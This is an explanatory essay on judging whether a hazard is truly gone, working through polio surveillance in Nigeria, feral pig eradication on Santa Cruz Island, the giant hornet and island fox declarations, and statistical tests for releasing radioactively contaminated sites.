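A hazard can persist through a long period without detections, as wild poliovirus did in Nigeria. Laboratories there detected the virus in July 2014, then found none in any paralysed child or sewage sample from August 2014 to June 2016. WHO removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015.

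A model at the time supported this optimism. Using data up to March 2015, Famulare estimated an 84 percent probability that the virus was gone. If it was not, he estimated a more than 99 percent chance that a case would be detected by the end of the year. No case was detected, so the two estimates together imply a probability above 99.8 percent that the virus was gone by the start of 2016. However, he allowed for imperfect surveillance only by halving the assumed rate at which infections produce cases, a method that Nightingale and colleagues call crude.

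In July 2016, after 23 months without a detection, wild poliovirus was found in paralysed children in Borno, a state in north-eastern Nigeria where armed conflict had cut off many communities. (Nightingale and colleagues give the number of cases as two in one passage and four in another.) The viruses were not closely related to one another and had only a weak genetic link to one last seen in the region in 2013. They had not been imported. The virus had apparently been spreading there undetected for between two and a half and three and a half years, perhaps longer than the full waiting period. The waiting period restarted, and Africa was not certified until 2020.

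Nightingale and colleagues went back to the Nigerian data to ask how confident anyone should have been. They built a scenario tree with two ways of detecting an infected child:

- Through paralysis, the child has to become paralysed, someone has to report it, health workers have to collect usable stool samples, and the laboratory has to find the virus in them.
- Through sewage, the child has to live near a sampling site and be shedding virus when someone takes a sample, the sample has to be good enough, and the laboratory has to find the virus.

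They estimated these probabilities month by month for each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas (roughly districts) and gave more weight to those at higher risk. Their design prevalence was 1 infection per 100,000 children under 15 in at least one district. At that level, the national system had only a 5 to 9 percent chance of finding the virus in any month between 2014 and 2016, and a 6 to 12 percent chance from 2016 to 2020.

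Starting from even odds, one analysis of paralysis reports and sewage tests calculated an 85 percent probability that Nigeria was free of wild poliovirus by July 2016, with an uncertainty interval of 77 to 90 percent. Paralysis reports alone would have given 75 percent, and sewage tests alone 65 percent. For August 2020, the two sources together gave 98 percent.

Bayes' theorem roughly reproduces the first result. With a constant monthly sensitivity of 7 percent, the chance of missing the virus for 23 months is 0.93^23, or 0.19. Starting from a 50 percent probability that the virus is gone, the updated probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.19), or 84 percent. Nightingale and colleagues also allowed for a chance of about 1 in 1,000 each month that someone would bring the virus back, which lowers the figure to 83 percent.

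The later period had 49 months without a detected case, with a 9 percent chance each month of detecting the hazard if it was present. This gives a 98 percent probability of elimination with the allowance for reintroduction and 99 percent without it. Waiting longer would have raised the probability very little, because each new month brings a new chance of reintroduction, which limits the probability to about 99 percent at those rates.

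### How good averages hid the gap

Nigeria's surveillance was excellent by the usual indicators. The target for reported paralysis was 2 cases a year per 100,000 children, and most districts reported at least ten times that rate. Around 2016, the national average was 18 per 100,000, and health workers collected adequate stool samples in 99 percent of cases.

Sewage sampling also looked better than it was, because it provided almost no evidence about most of the country. The typical site had 169,000 people living within 5 kilometres, well above the planners' goal of 100,000. But many districts had no working site, and on average only 3 percent of a district's population lived near one in a given month. Where sites covered more than a tenth of a district's people, they had a 96 percent chance of detecting the virus at the design prevalence, but the average chance across all districts was 2.6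 percent.

More recent figures may also overstate coverage. In 2025 the Initiative reported that Africa's 528 sewage sites covered 789 million people, or 56 percent of the region's population, which is about 1.5 million people per site. If each site captured the intended 100,000, together they would cover less than 4 percent of the population, close to what Nightingale and colleagues found in Nigeria. Only 62 of the sites met the sample-quality benchmark of finding other gut viruses in at least half of the samples.

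Conflict in Borno probably disrupted clinics, vaccination and the reporting of paralysis, yet rates of reported paralysis stayed above target in the vast majority of Nigeria's districts. Cases from families who can reach a clinic can give a whole district a high rate, even if nobody sees the children in villages cut off by fighting.

The model has the same weakness, because it estimates each district's chance of reporting a case from these rates. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that if the virus survived, there was a 30 percent chance that it survived only in places where surveillance could not detect it. After 23 months without a case, with a 7 percent monthly chance of detection elsewhere, the probability that the virus was gone would be 70 percent instead of 84. Waiting longer could never raise it above 77 percent unless the virus spread to somewhere surveillance could detect it.

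### Testing the claim of validation

Nightingale and colleagues present the Nigerian data as a validation of their method. The level of confidence in elimination that it calculated was too low to support a declaration in July 2016, when the virus was still present, but very high in 2020, after the virus had gone. They argue that this supports using the method in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Two periods in one country make an easy test. Any method that reached 95 percent confidence after the 23rd month and before the 49th would have passed it. The old three-year rule would also have passed, because it would have withheld certification in 2016 and allowed it in 2020. The test therefore can't show that the model is better than the rule it might replace.

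The model's probabilities did not perform especially well. It gave the persistence of the virus in 2016 a probability of about 15 percent and its absence in 2020 a probability of 98 percent, so it gave the pair of outcomes about 15 percent. Guessing 50 percent both times would have given the pair 25 percent. Two outcomes are far too few to establish whether the model is better or worse than tossing a coin.

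The result also depends on the design prevalence, which Nightingale and colleagues describe as a pragmatic choice. With 1 infection per 10,000 children instead of 1 per 100,000, the model would have passed 95 percent after about 12 months, in mid-2015. With 1 per 1,000, it would have taken four months. They use the same evidence twice when they reject the laxer values because the virus is known to have persisted, and then count the stricter value's match with events as support for the model. A different starting probability also changes the timeline substantially, though in their analysis every version passed 95 percent before August 2020.

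The persistence of the virus did not prove the laxer calculation wrong. In mid-2015, the virus may have survived in Borno even though no district had more than 1 infection per 10,000 children. The calculation would then have been correct, but it would not have justified declaring the virus gone.

The estimate for paralysis reports is also puzzlingly high. At the stated design prevalence, one or two of the 100,000 to 200,000 children in a district would be infected, each with at most about a 0.5 percent chance of being detected through paralysis. Yet for paralysis reports alone, the article gives a 75 percent probability of freedom after 23 months, which requires a monthly sensitivity of nearly 5 percent. The main text does not explain the difference. If the true sensitivity was lower, the probability of freedom in July 2016 should also have been lower than 85 percent.

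The method's main practical advantage is still that estimating sensitivity district by district shows where a programme would miss almost every case. A national average or a count of years without a case cannot show this. A more demanding test of the method would be to publish monthly probabilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan in advance and compare them with what is later observed.

### Vaccine-derived outbreaks and parasites

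The commission has not yet decided how long to wait after outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus. Type 2 paralyses a smaller share of the people it infects than type 1 does, so paralysis reports are less informative and sewage testing matters more. In November 2024 the commission reviewed an analysis that applied the same framework to four such outbreaks. In Nigeria, which tests sewage widely, confidence in elimination could still pass 95 percent within three years. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would need more than twice as long. South Sudan might need even longer, since fewer than 3 percent of its districts had a sewage testing site.

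According to that analysis, spreading sites across a region appears to provide more information than taking extra samples at a few sites, as the statistics of clustered samples would predict. The high risk of reintroduction from neighbouring outbreaks lengthened the wait further and left the commission to decide how large an area a declaration should cover.

For some parasites, biology is a better basis for choosing the design prevalence. Many parasitic worms can breed only if a male and a female infect the same person. Below a certain threshold of infection, most worms never find a mate, and the population dies out without further treatment. A survey that shows infection is below this threshold is good evidence that the parasite will disappear, even if some people still carry it. Michael and colleagues, whose 2018 work Nightingale and colleagues cite, combined predictions from transmission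 models with disease surveys for this purpose. The conclusion depends on the accuracy of the model that supplies the threshold, and people arriving from untreated areas can push infection back above it.

Nightingale and colleagues found no firm evidence for a comparable threshold for polio. Researchers have also applied the freedom-from-infection approach to malaria, where any threshold would vary with the local mosquitoes and the season. An application to dengue in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta avoided this problem by setting the design prevalence at a single case in the whole population. This is the strictest possible standard, but a surveillance system is so unlikely to detect a single case that each month without a detection adds very little confidence.

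## Searches that confirm a pest has been removed

People who remove animal pests can search for survivors and measure how often their methods find an animal that is there, whereas polio programmes mostly have to wait for an infected child to fall ill. Pest managers can therefore use a very strict design prevalence. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, explain that a search usually aims to detect a single occupied patch of land, because the manager is looking for the last survivor.

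### Removal and confirmation

An eradication has a removal phase, in which people kill or dig up the pest, and a confirmation phase, in which they check that none is left. Confirmation normally starts once people stop finding the pest, so almost all of its data are zeros. By rule of thumb, managers often end it after two years without a detection for animals, or three to five for weeds. Ramsey and colleagues criticise such rules because they ignore the consequences of being wrong.

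Santa Cruz Island, off southern California, had feral pigs from the 1850s, when farm animals escaped. Its owners, The Nature Conservancy and the US National Park Service, hired a New Zealand company, Prohunt, to remove them. *A New Approach for Ungulate Eradication* (Macdonald and Walker 2008) is the company's own account. A fence divided the island's 246 square kilometres into five zones. In each zone, Prohunt set traps, then shot pigs from a helicopter, and finally sent in hunters on foot with dogs. Traps and the helicopter removed 4,629 pigs, and the hunters on foot killed the 261 that those methods had missed.

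| Ground hunting, all zones | Hunter-days | Pigs killed | Hunter-days per pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sweep | 593 | 211 | 2.8 |
| Second sweep | 518 | 47 | 11 |
| Return visits to favoured spots | 81 | 3 | 27 |

The number of kills alone cannot show whether the pig population is shrinking. If hunters killed 211 pigs one month and 47 the next, the drop could simply mean that they hunted much less in the second month. The hunter-days rule this out, because each pig took about four times as many in the second sweep as in the first. *Tools for Developing Cost-Effective Decisions for Managing Invasive Pest Eradications* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) therefore estimates progress from removals recorded together with hunting effort.

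A catch-effort model uses these records to estimate how many animals are left. The simplest version assumes that each hunter-day removes the same fraction of the pigs still present. In Zone 5, hunters killed 72 pigs in 161 hunter-days and then 15 in 118. A fraction of about 0.9 percent per hunter-day fits both figures, and implies that there were about 95 pigs at the start and eight at the end. An analyst who assumed equal effort in the two sweeps would have estimated only four left.

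Hunters then spent another 24 hunter-days in Zone 5. The model predicts one or two kills for that effort, and they made two. By the estimate, about six pigs were left, but later monitoring found only one. The estimate may have been too high, which would be unsurprising with such small counts. Prohunt also killed 66 pigs across the island by other means, which are not included in its zone totals.

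A similar model did well on San Nicolas, another Californian island, where trappers and hunters removed 57 feral cats. Towards the end of the project, Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues estimated that one to four cats remained, and the team found two more (*Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, 2010). The researchers also calculated that searchers would need to cover 55 kilometres without finding a sign of a cat to be 99 percent certain that none was left.

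### Measuring how often a search succeeds

*Framework for undertaking eradication programs on insular populations of vertebrate pests* (Ramsey and Will, 2012) describes three sources of information about detection probability. Analysts can use the fall in catches during removal, or the way detections change with some feature of the survey, such as the distance between the observer and the animal. They can also mark some animals and measure what proportion is detected again.

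Releasing marked animals is the most direct way to measure hunters' detection probability. If a team releases 20 collared pigs into a zone and the hunters find 18, that probability is about 90 percent. Prohunt originally proposed this but dropped the idea after discussion with The Nature Conservancy, because catching pigs only to release and hunt them again would take too much time. The decision made sense for the hunt, but it left the project without a simple way to check how many pigs its hunters missed.

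Prohunt relied instead on Judas pigs, sterilised and radio-collared animals released to lead hunters to other pigs. Pigs are social, and hormone implants kept the sows attractive to boars. Tracking the Judas pigs led to 94 kills, including the last wild pigs in two of the zones. Once a Judas pig had gone a long time without meeting an uncollared pig, the team called it a Sentinel and used it for monitoring. At least 70 Sentinels were on the island for most of the monitoring phase, and a helicopter crew located each one every third day.

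How often the Sentinel pigs met each other gives a rough idea of how well they could find a surviving pig. In the four zones with records, crews located Sentinels 2,072 times, and about a third of the time the pig was with another Sentinel. A sociable survivor would probably have been found before long. But an old boar may live alone, and would then meet Sentinels less often than they met each other.

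Prohunt also tested cameras on pigs whose movements it knew from GPS collars. In Zone 2, where 12 collared pigs lived, cameras at ten small plots recorded them on five occasions in 20 days. In Zone 4, with 11 collared pigs and corn as bait, the cameras recorded 13 visits in 20 days. If visits were random, a single pig would have had about a 34 percent chance of appearing at least once in the first trial and 69 percent in the second. Macdonald and Walker credit the bait for the difference, but Zone 4 was also little more than half the size of Zone 2, and the trials took place in different months. The team placed the Zone 2 plots where it knew collared pigs lived, so a pig in an unknown place would have been harder to detect.

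A test can also show that a search method doesn't work before anyone relies on it. The original plan was to confirm the eradication with a heat-sensing camera mounted on the helicopter. When the team tried one in February 2006, it could not detect pigs under the dense bushes where they usually hid. If Prohunt had skipped the trial, flights that detected no pigs could have looked like convincing evidence of eradication even if many pigs remained.

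To combine evidence from many devices, analysts need to know how the chance of detection falls with distance. The usual model has one number for the chance that a device at the centre of an animal's range detects the animal in one night, and another for how quickly that chance declines further out. Suppose the chance at the centre is 10 percent and the decline follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 metres. Over 30 nights, a camera has a 96 percent chance of detecting the animal at the centre, 34 percent at 200 metres and 3 percent at 300 metres. A map of these chances shows where a survivor could live without coming near any device.

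The same approach works when the detector is an animal. *Spatially-explicit wildlife surveillance to prove freedom from diseases or pests* describes how to turn the movements of Judas pigs into such a map. This avoids having to estimate what share of the population has been sampled, which is hard for wild animals that nobody has counted.

### When the survivors are the wary ones

All of these estimates come from animals that were caught, but any survivors may have escaped because they were harder to catch. A pig that has heard dogs and seen other pigs shot is likely to hide the next time. The project's managers therefore had to ask whether the pigs were gone or had become better at escaping detection (Morrison, Macdonald and colleagues, 2007, *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end*).

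Removal records cannot show whether any pigs remain, because a graph of total kills against total effort levels off in the same way whether the last pig has died or the remaining pigs have learned to avoid the hunters. Ramsey and Will therefore recommend running a separate monitoring method alongside the removal. Cameras help because an animal that avoids traps may still walk past a camera.

Prohunt tried to prevent the problem by never letting a pig escape and learn to avoid hunters. Its hunters left a group alone unless they were confident of killing every pig in it. They trapped first, because trapping disturbed the other pigs least, and used dogs last, when few pigs remained to learn about them. The island's pigs also had little experience of people, having been hunted only occasionally, and on foot, in the previous eight years. Prohunt's approach made the hunt faster. It also made the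 statistics more believable, because a catch-effort model that assumes all pigs are equally catchable gives wrong estimates when the survivors are much warier than the rest.

The Judas and Sentinel pigs all failed to detect one uncollared pig in Zone 5, which was later caught with a net gun. Macdonald and Walker attribute this to a schedule change that cut trapping short there. Traps caught less than 2 percent of the pigs in Zone 5, compared with 20 to 23 percent elsewhere. One pig is too little evidence to confirm their explanation, but it shows that Sentinels could miss a survivor.

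### Deciding that the pigs were gone

The Nature Conservancy hired the New Zealand institute Landcare Research to work out how much more searching the island needed. This was a useful check because Prohunt's contract tied its payments to pig-free zones, which gave the company a strong reason to finish the job but also a reason to believe it had finished. However, Prohunt's own crews did the extra searching.

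Landcare calculated the chance that an undetected pig remained in each zone and mapped the areas that Sentinels had rarely visited. It asked for further searches of 31 to 48 percent of each zone, normally once from the air and once on foot. Prohunt found this odd because the Sentinels avoided those areas as poor habitat, and a surviving pig would probably avoid them too. The company searched them anyway, and also searched places where its hunters thought a pig might be.

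Whether an extra search should cover poor habitat that nobody has searched or good habitat that is already monitored depends on how likely a surviving pig is to live in each. Suppose the pig has a 10 percent chance of living in poor habitat and a 90 percent chance of living in good habitat, where the Sentinels would detect it 95 percent of the time. An extra search that finds 60 percent of the pigs in the area it covers would raise the overall chance of detecting the pig by 6 percentage points in poor habitat, but only 2.7 points in good habitat. If the pig has a 2 percent chance of living in poor habitat, searching the good habitat again is better.

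In *Quantifying eradication success* (2009), Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison fitted a catch-effort model to the hunting records to estimate how the probability of detecting a pig rose with the distance searched, separately for the helicopter and for hunters on foot. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that no pigs remained after a search found none. They considered stopping the search either when the probability that undetected pigs remain falls below a set limit or when the expected cost is lowest.

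Under either rule, the amount of searching required depended heavily on how confident people had been beforehand. This dependence faded only above 30 kilometres of flying, or 38 kilometres of walking, per square kilometre. Covering the whole island at that intensity would take about 7,400 kilometres of flying. Hunters on Santa Cruz moved in lines 100 to 150 metres apart, so 38 kilometres of walking per square kilometre equals roughly four to six sweeps.

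The starting probability of freedom matters because it determines how much the search still has to prove. If q is the starting probability and T is the target, the required surveillance sensitivity is:

(T − q) / (T × (1 − q))

A manager who is 90 percent sure that the pigs are gone needs a search with a sensitivity of 53 percent to become 95 percent sure, or 91 percent to become 99 percent sure. If she starts out 50 percent sure, she needs a sensitivity of 95 percent just to become 95 percent sure.

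After killing the last Sentinels, the crew made extra search flights over all of Santa Cruz in January and again in March 2007, when fresh grass would have made new digging easy to see, and found no pigs. Visitors reported six possible sightings of pigs or their traces, but none turned out to involve a pig. In August 2007 the owners announced that the campaign had succeeded, after removing 5,036 pigs at a cost of $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*.

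Prohunt also kept blood and tissue samples from about 250 of the pigs. If a pig ever appears on the island, a laboratory can compare its genes with theirs to tell whether the hunters missed its ancestors, which would make the declaration false, or somebody brought it from the mainland. The managers took seriously the possibility that an opponent of the killing might bring one over.

### The northern giant hornet

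Most official declarations rest on less detailed calculations. On 18 December 2024, the Washington State Department of Agriculture and the US Department of Agriculture declared the northern giant hornet eradicated from the United States. The hornet, a large Asian species that attacks honeybee hives, was first found in Washington in December 2019, in Whatcom County on the Canadian border. In 2020, entomologists tied radio transmitters to captured hornets there, followed them to a nest and destroyed it. They destroyed three more nests in the county in 2021. Traps and public reports then produced no confirmed hornets for three years.

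The hornet's biology is a better reason for waiting three years than the similar waiting periods used for polio. A colony dies in winter, and only its young queens survive to start new nests in spring. A nest missed in 2021 could have led to several by 2024, which would have been easier to find. Ramsey and colleagues include such growth in their calculations for large areas. In a hypothetical case where each nest has a 50 percent chance of being detected in its year, a single nest replaced by one new nest every year would have a 12.5 percent chance of escaping detection for three years. If the number of nests doubled each year, from one to two to four, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.8 percent.

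The public supplied about half of the confirmed detections in Washington, so the declaration depends partly on people recognising the hornet and reporting it. In October 2024, two months before the declaration, a resident of Kitsap County, well south of the known nests, reported a suspicious hornet. Officials could not obtain the insect to identify it. They set traps and asked residents to look out for more, but found nothing further.

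The unconfirmed sighting in Kitsap County is weak evidence, because people often mistake one insect for another. The false reports of pigs on Santa Cruz also suggest that people misidentify animals. But the sighting was outside the area where all the known nests had been. Three years of empty traps in Whatcom County provide little information about a separate arrival in Kitsap, so the traps that officials later set in Kitsap were more relevant. The agencies asked the public to keep reporting suspicious hornets after the declaration.

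### Stopping when another search costs more than it is worth

*Optimal eradication* (Regan and colleagues, 2006), an article about invasive plants, proposes a way to choose when to stop searching. Like the cost-based approach to livestock surveys, the method weighs the cost of more surveillance against the expected cost of stopping too soon. The best time to stop is when the sum of the two is lowest.

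Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a pest remains. A survey costs $10,000 and has a 60 percent chance of finding the pest if it is there, and a false declaration would cost $1 million. If the manager plans n surveys, the chance that the pest remains and every survey misses it is 0.3 × 0.4^n. The expected cost in dollars is therefore:

10,000n + 1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.4^n

| Surveys | Cost of surveys | Expected cost of a false declaration | Total | Chance that the pest remains if all surveys find nothing |
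|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 30% |
| 1 | $10,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 | 14.6% |
| 2 | $20,000 | $48,000 | $68,000 | 6.4% |
| 3 | $30,000 | $19,200 | $49,200 | 2.7% |
| 4 | $40,000 | $7,680 | $47,680 | 1.1% |
| 5 | $50,000 | $3,072 | $53,072 | 0.4% |

The total is lowest at four surveys. The manager can reach the same answer by asking each time what the next survey is worth. After three surveys without a find, the pest remains with a probability of 2.7 percent, and a fourth survey would find it 60 percent of the time. Avoiding a $1 million mistake with that probability is worth about $16,000, so the fourth survey is worth its price. A fifth would be worth only about $6,500. (The calculation ignores the cost of removing any pest that a survey finds.)

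### Costs that nobody knows

The most obvious criticism concerns the $1 million figure. In a 2023 review, Ramsey and colleagues call the rule theoretically sound but say the cost of a false declaration is hard to quantify. Managers can estimate the cost of repeating the work, but lost reputation and harm to native species are hard to price. Even the cost of repeating the work is uncertain, because it depends on how early survivors are found. If pigs had survived on Santa Cruz and spread across the island again, the owners might have had to spend another $5 million. Finding the survivors while the fences still confined them to one zone would have cost much less.

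The best number of surveys varies much less than the guessed cost of a false declaration. It is four if a false declaration costs $1 million, one if it costs $100,000, and six if it costs $10 million. A hundredfold difference in the guess therefore changes the plan by five surveys, or $50,000. Those five surveys still make a serious difference to confidence, because one survey leaves a 14.6 percent chance that the pest remains and six leave less than 0.2 percent.

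An error in the detection probability can be just as harmful, and people are less likely to notice it. If each survey has only a 30 percent chance of finding wary survivors, four surveys leave a 9 percent chance that the pest remains, and the manager should have planned seven. Regan's method assumes that the detection probability and the starting probability are known, and according to the review, this is its main weakness.

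The chosen survey method may miss some survivors however often it is repeated, as may have happened with poliovirus in the cut-off villages of Borno. If there is a one in five chance that a surviving animal has learned to avoid the survey completely, the chance that the pest is still present cannot fall below 7.9 percent, however many surveys are done. Under the cost rule, the manager would stop after three surveys, when that chance is still 9.7 percent, because a fourth would cost more than it is worth. She should not declare success on that basis, but should switch to a method that could find the animal.

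Many managers prefer to set a target probability that the pest is gone, such as 95 or 99 percent, and search until they reach it. Landcare Research's *Knowing when to walk away* reduces the decision to how confident managers were before they searched, how hard they searched, and how confident they want to be. An island's owners, neighbours and funders can all understand a target and agree on it before anyone knows the results. A manager under pressure to finish can also lower her estimate of the damage from a false declaration more easily than she can lower a published target.

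The 2023 review acknowledges that the target is arbitrary, but it still implies a judgement about costs. In the example, a manager who stops when the chance of presence reaches 5 percent is acting as if a false declaration costs about $333,000. If she waits for 1 percent, she is acting as if it costs about $1.7 million. People can use these figures to check whether the target is reasonable. Where most of the harm is to a species that lives nowhere else, the manager may be unable to name a figure but still be sure that it exceeds $333,000, which is enough to reject the 95 percent target.

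A fixed target also has to apply to the right area. If managers divide a region into ten zones and declare each one free with 95 percent confidence, the chance that all ten are free is only about 60 percent, assuming the zones are independent. For five zones, as on Santa Cruz, it is 77 percent. The review recommends keeping inexpensive surveillance, such as public reports, running in the finished zones while the hunters move on. Any survivors will probably multiply and become easier to detect.

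### The island foxes, 2016

The pigs of Santa Cruz also indirectly harmed the island fox, a cat-sized relative of the mainland grey fox. According to *An irruption interrupted*, an article about the island's wild turkeys, the pigs were a steady source of food for golden eagles, which settled on the island and caught foxes too. Around 2000, as few as 15 foxes remained on each of the neighbouring islands of San Miguel and Santa Rosa, and about 55 on Santa Cruz. In 2004 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the foxes of these three islands and of Santa Catalina as endangered.

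Under the Endangered Species Act, the Service must assess five kinds of threat before taking a species off the list: loss of habitat, overuse by people, disease or predation, inadequate legal protection, and any other natural or human cause. For the foxes, the central questions were whether eagles were still killing them and whether a disease could spread quickly through an island's population. In August 2016 the Service removed the foxes of San Miguel, Santa Rosa and Santa Cruz from the list. By then they numbered about 700, 1,200 and 2,100, respectively.

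The evidence for delisting came from just three islands. Each island has its own subspecies, which lives nowhere else, so the findings did not need to be extrapolated to other populations. But with so few islands, there was little experience from which to judge how often eagles or a new disease might arrive.

Much of the evidence was also stronger than a search that found nothing. Biologists had caught and moved more than 40 golden eagles, the pigs were gone, and the fox populations had grown many times over, which would have been very unlikely under heavy predation. The recovery plan required that a fox population have no more than a 5 percent chance of falling to 30 or fewer within 50 years. Analysts had to calculate this risk from cautious estimates of numbers and deaths, and it had to stay that low for at least five years.

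In the late 1990s, distemper killed most of the foxes on Santa Catalina. A raccoon that arrived on a boat probably brought the disease. The foxes later recovered from about 100 to more than 1,800, and the disease had gone, but boats and pet dogs still come to the island all the time and could bring it back. The Service therefore changed the foxes' status from endangered to threatened instead of delisting them.

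Federal law requires at least five years of monitoring after a recovered species leaves the list. The plan for the foxes was to keep estimating their numbers and to follow radio-collared animals, so that biologists could find dead ones quickly and learn what had killed them. If eagles killed 5 percent of an island's foxes each year, biologists following 60 collared foxes would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one such death within a year, assuming the collared foxes faced the same risk as the others. If monitoring reveals a serious new danger, the Service can use an emergency procedure to relist the foxes.

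## Measurements at cleaned-up sites

Unlike the pigs that hunters eradicated from Santa Cruz, a contaminant cannot be removed from soil or groundwater down to the last atom. Regulators of polluted land therefore usually set a limit and treat a site as clean once measurements show that the level is below it. The measurements are seldom all zero, and some may be close to the limit, so the regulator has to decide how far below the limit the average must be before releasing the land for housing or farming.

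The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the departments of energy and defense share one method for radioactive sites in the United States. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026) describes the method for building surfaces and surface soil, and replaces a version from August 2000. The agencies present its contents as recommendations, which each site's plan can adapt.

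### Survey units and the release limit

Investigators first study a site's history and earlier measurements, then divide the land and buildings into survey units with fairly uniform conditions. A road used by waste trucks and the field beside it would normally be separate units. Each unit passes or fails on its own measurements, so investigators don't have to extrapolate from one unit to another. The units most likely to be contaminated get the closest scanning. Investigators don't survey land that they judge, mainly from records, to have been unaffected.

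The release limit is based on the radiation dose that a future resident or worker is allowed to receive. Modellers calculate the soil concentration that would cause that dose. Because the dose builds up over years as people move around, the main limit applies to the average concentration across the unit.

Investigators can test a unit against the limit with the Sign test, which only requires counting the samples below the limit. Suppose an investigator takes eight samples at unbiased locations. If the typical (median) level in the unit were at or above the limit, each sample would have at most an even chance of falling below it, and seven or more of the eight would do so at most 3.5 percent of the time. She can pass the unit if at least seven are below the limit. Six are not enough, because chance alone could produce six or more 14.5 percent of the time. With 16 samples, she needs 12.

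The Sign test is for radioactive substances that do not occur naturally at the site. For those that do, investigators also sample an uncontaminated reference area and compare it with the site using the Wilcoxon rank sum test.

The number of samples needed depends on how far the expected level is below the limit, relative to the spread of the measurements. If planners accept a 5 percent risk of each kind of error, the usual formula for the Sign test gives 74 samples when the gap is half a standard deviation, 24 when it is one, and 11 when it is three. An owner who digs out more soil can therefore take fewer samples.

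### Small hot spots

An acceptable average can hide a small area of intense contamination. If a survey unit of 2,000 square metres has 20 samples on a square grid, each sample represents 100 square metres, and a round hot spot of 10 square metres has a 10 percent chance of containing a sampling point. A hundred samples would raise the chance to 50 percent.

Surveyors therefore also scan the ground by moving a detector over it. The concentration limit is higher for a small area than for the whole unit, because the same concentration over a smaller area generally gives people a smaller dose. For substances that harm people mainly when swallowed or inhaled, the dose is roughly proportional to the area, so an area a tenth the size could contain about ten times the concentration.

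If the scanner cannot detect contamination at that higher level, surveyors can place the samples closer together. Any hot spot that fits between the samples must then be smaller, so its limit is higher and easier for the scanner to detect. Scanners are so insensitive to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, that surveyors would have to keep adding samples indefinitely. Planners must then choose the smallest hot spot that matters and the acceptable risk of missing it. This choice serves the same purpose as the design prevalence in a livestock survey.

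Mixing soil from several places into one sample saves laboratory fees but dilutes any hot spot. If a sample combines soil from four places, EPA lowers the level that triggers further investigation to a quarter of the hot-spot limit.

Buried contamination is even harder to assess. NRC has issued guidance on applying the method to open pits before refilling them. In a draft paper, SC&A (2022), an NRC contractor, identified gaps in the guidance for the subsurface, including the lack of a definition of a hot spot.

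### Two scenarios with opposite presumptions

Investigators normally presume that a unit exceeds the limit until the data show otherwise, which the agencies call Scenario A. Scenario B starts from the opposite presumption, that the unit meets the limit. EPA reasons that the starting presumption should make the more harmful mistake harder to commit. For most sites that mistake is releasing contaminated land, so most sites should use Scenario A.

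Scenario B exists because some release rules require "no added radioactivity", which sets the limit at zero. No measurement can show that a level is below zero, so no site could pass under Scenario A. Under Scenario B, planners choose a level above zero that the survey should be able to detect, and the unit passes if the survey finds no significant excess.

EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM) Revision 2 Factsheet* (2021) describes the draft released for public comment. It lists the main changes from the 2000 version, including the addition of Scenario B, surveys that rely on scanning alone, and explicit goals for measurement uncertainty. The draft excluded surveys for discrete radioactive particles, which need a different method.

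The two scenarios give site owners opposite incentives. Under Scenario A, an owner who takes too few samples is likely to fail even if the land is clean, so the owner has a reason to survey thoroughly. Under Scenario B, the same owner is likely to pass even if the land is contaminated. EPA therefore advises regulators to watch Scenario B surveys closely and requires investigators to calculate afterwards whether the survey had enough power to detect contamination.

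### The same samples under both presumptions

Suppose that eight soil samples average 4 against a limit of 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the true average is:

4 + 1.895 × 2/√8 = 5.3

The multiplier 1.895 comes from Student's t distribution, which is used because eight samples give only a rough idea of the spread. If the investigator presumes that the site is contaminated, she has to show that its average is below 5. The data are compatible with an average of 5.3, so the site fails. If she presumes that it is clean, she needs strong evidence of an average above 5 to fail it. The samples average 4, so the site passes.

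If she takes 16 samples and gets the same average and spread, the upper limit falls to 4 + 1.753 × 2/√16, or 4.9, and the site passes under both presumptions.

The table shows the highest sample average that would pass under each presumption, keeping the limit at 5 and the standard deviation at 2.

| Samples | Highest passing average if presumed contaminated | Highest passing average if presumed clean |
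|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 13.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

If a site's average falls between the two columns, whether it passes depends on whether it was presumed contaminated or clean. The gap between the columns is narrow with 64 samples. With two samples, a site presumed contaminated cannot pass, while a site presumed clean can pass with an average almost three times the limit.

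With eight samples, a site whose true average is 4 would wrongly fail about 64 percent of the time if presumed contaminated, and a site whose true average is 6 would wrongly pass just as often if presumed clean. Sixteen samples would cut both error rates to about 40 percent.

How often badly contaminated sites pass matters more than the exact cutoff, though a regulator might still object that 5 percent is arbitrary. EPA points out that health risk is proportional to dose in radiation protection models, so a site 10 percent over the limit poses only 10 percent more risk than one at the limit. In the example with eight samples, a site with a true average of 6 would pass well under 1 percent of the time if the investigator presumed it contaminated. If the investigator presumed it clean, even a site with a true average of 7 would pass about 19 percent of the time.

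The choice of test can also change the result. These eight readings have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2:

2, 3, 3, 3, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 8.5

Seven of them are below 5, so the site passes the Sign test even if it is presumed contaminated, although its upper limit is 5.3. The Sign test concerns the median, and one high reading affects it no more than a reading just above the limit of 5 would. EPA recommends comparing the average with the limit first, because in badly skewed data the average can exceed the limit while the median does not. This site would pass that check, since its average is 4. The reading of 8.5 might still keep the site from being cleared if it leads the investigator to look for a hot spot.

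### Readings below the detection limit

Laboratories often report a result as "less than 4", meaning that any contaminant present was below the level the instrument can reliably detect. The true level could be 0 or 3.9. If the release limit is 5, the sample was probably below it. If the release limit is 2, the result shows almost nothing, and eight such results would show little more. "Not detected" therefore counts as evidence that a site meets the release limit only if the detection limit is below the release limit.

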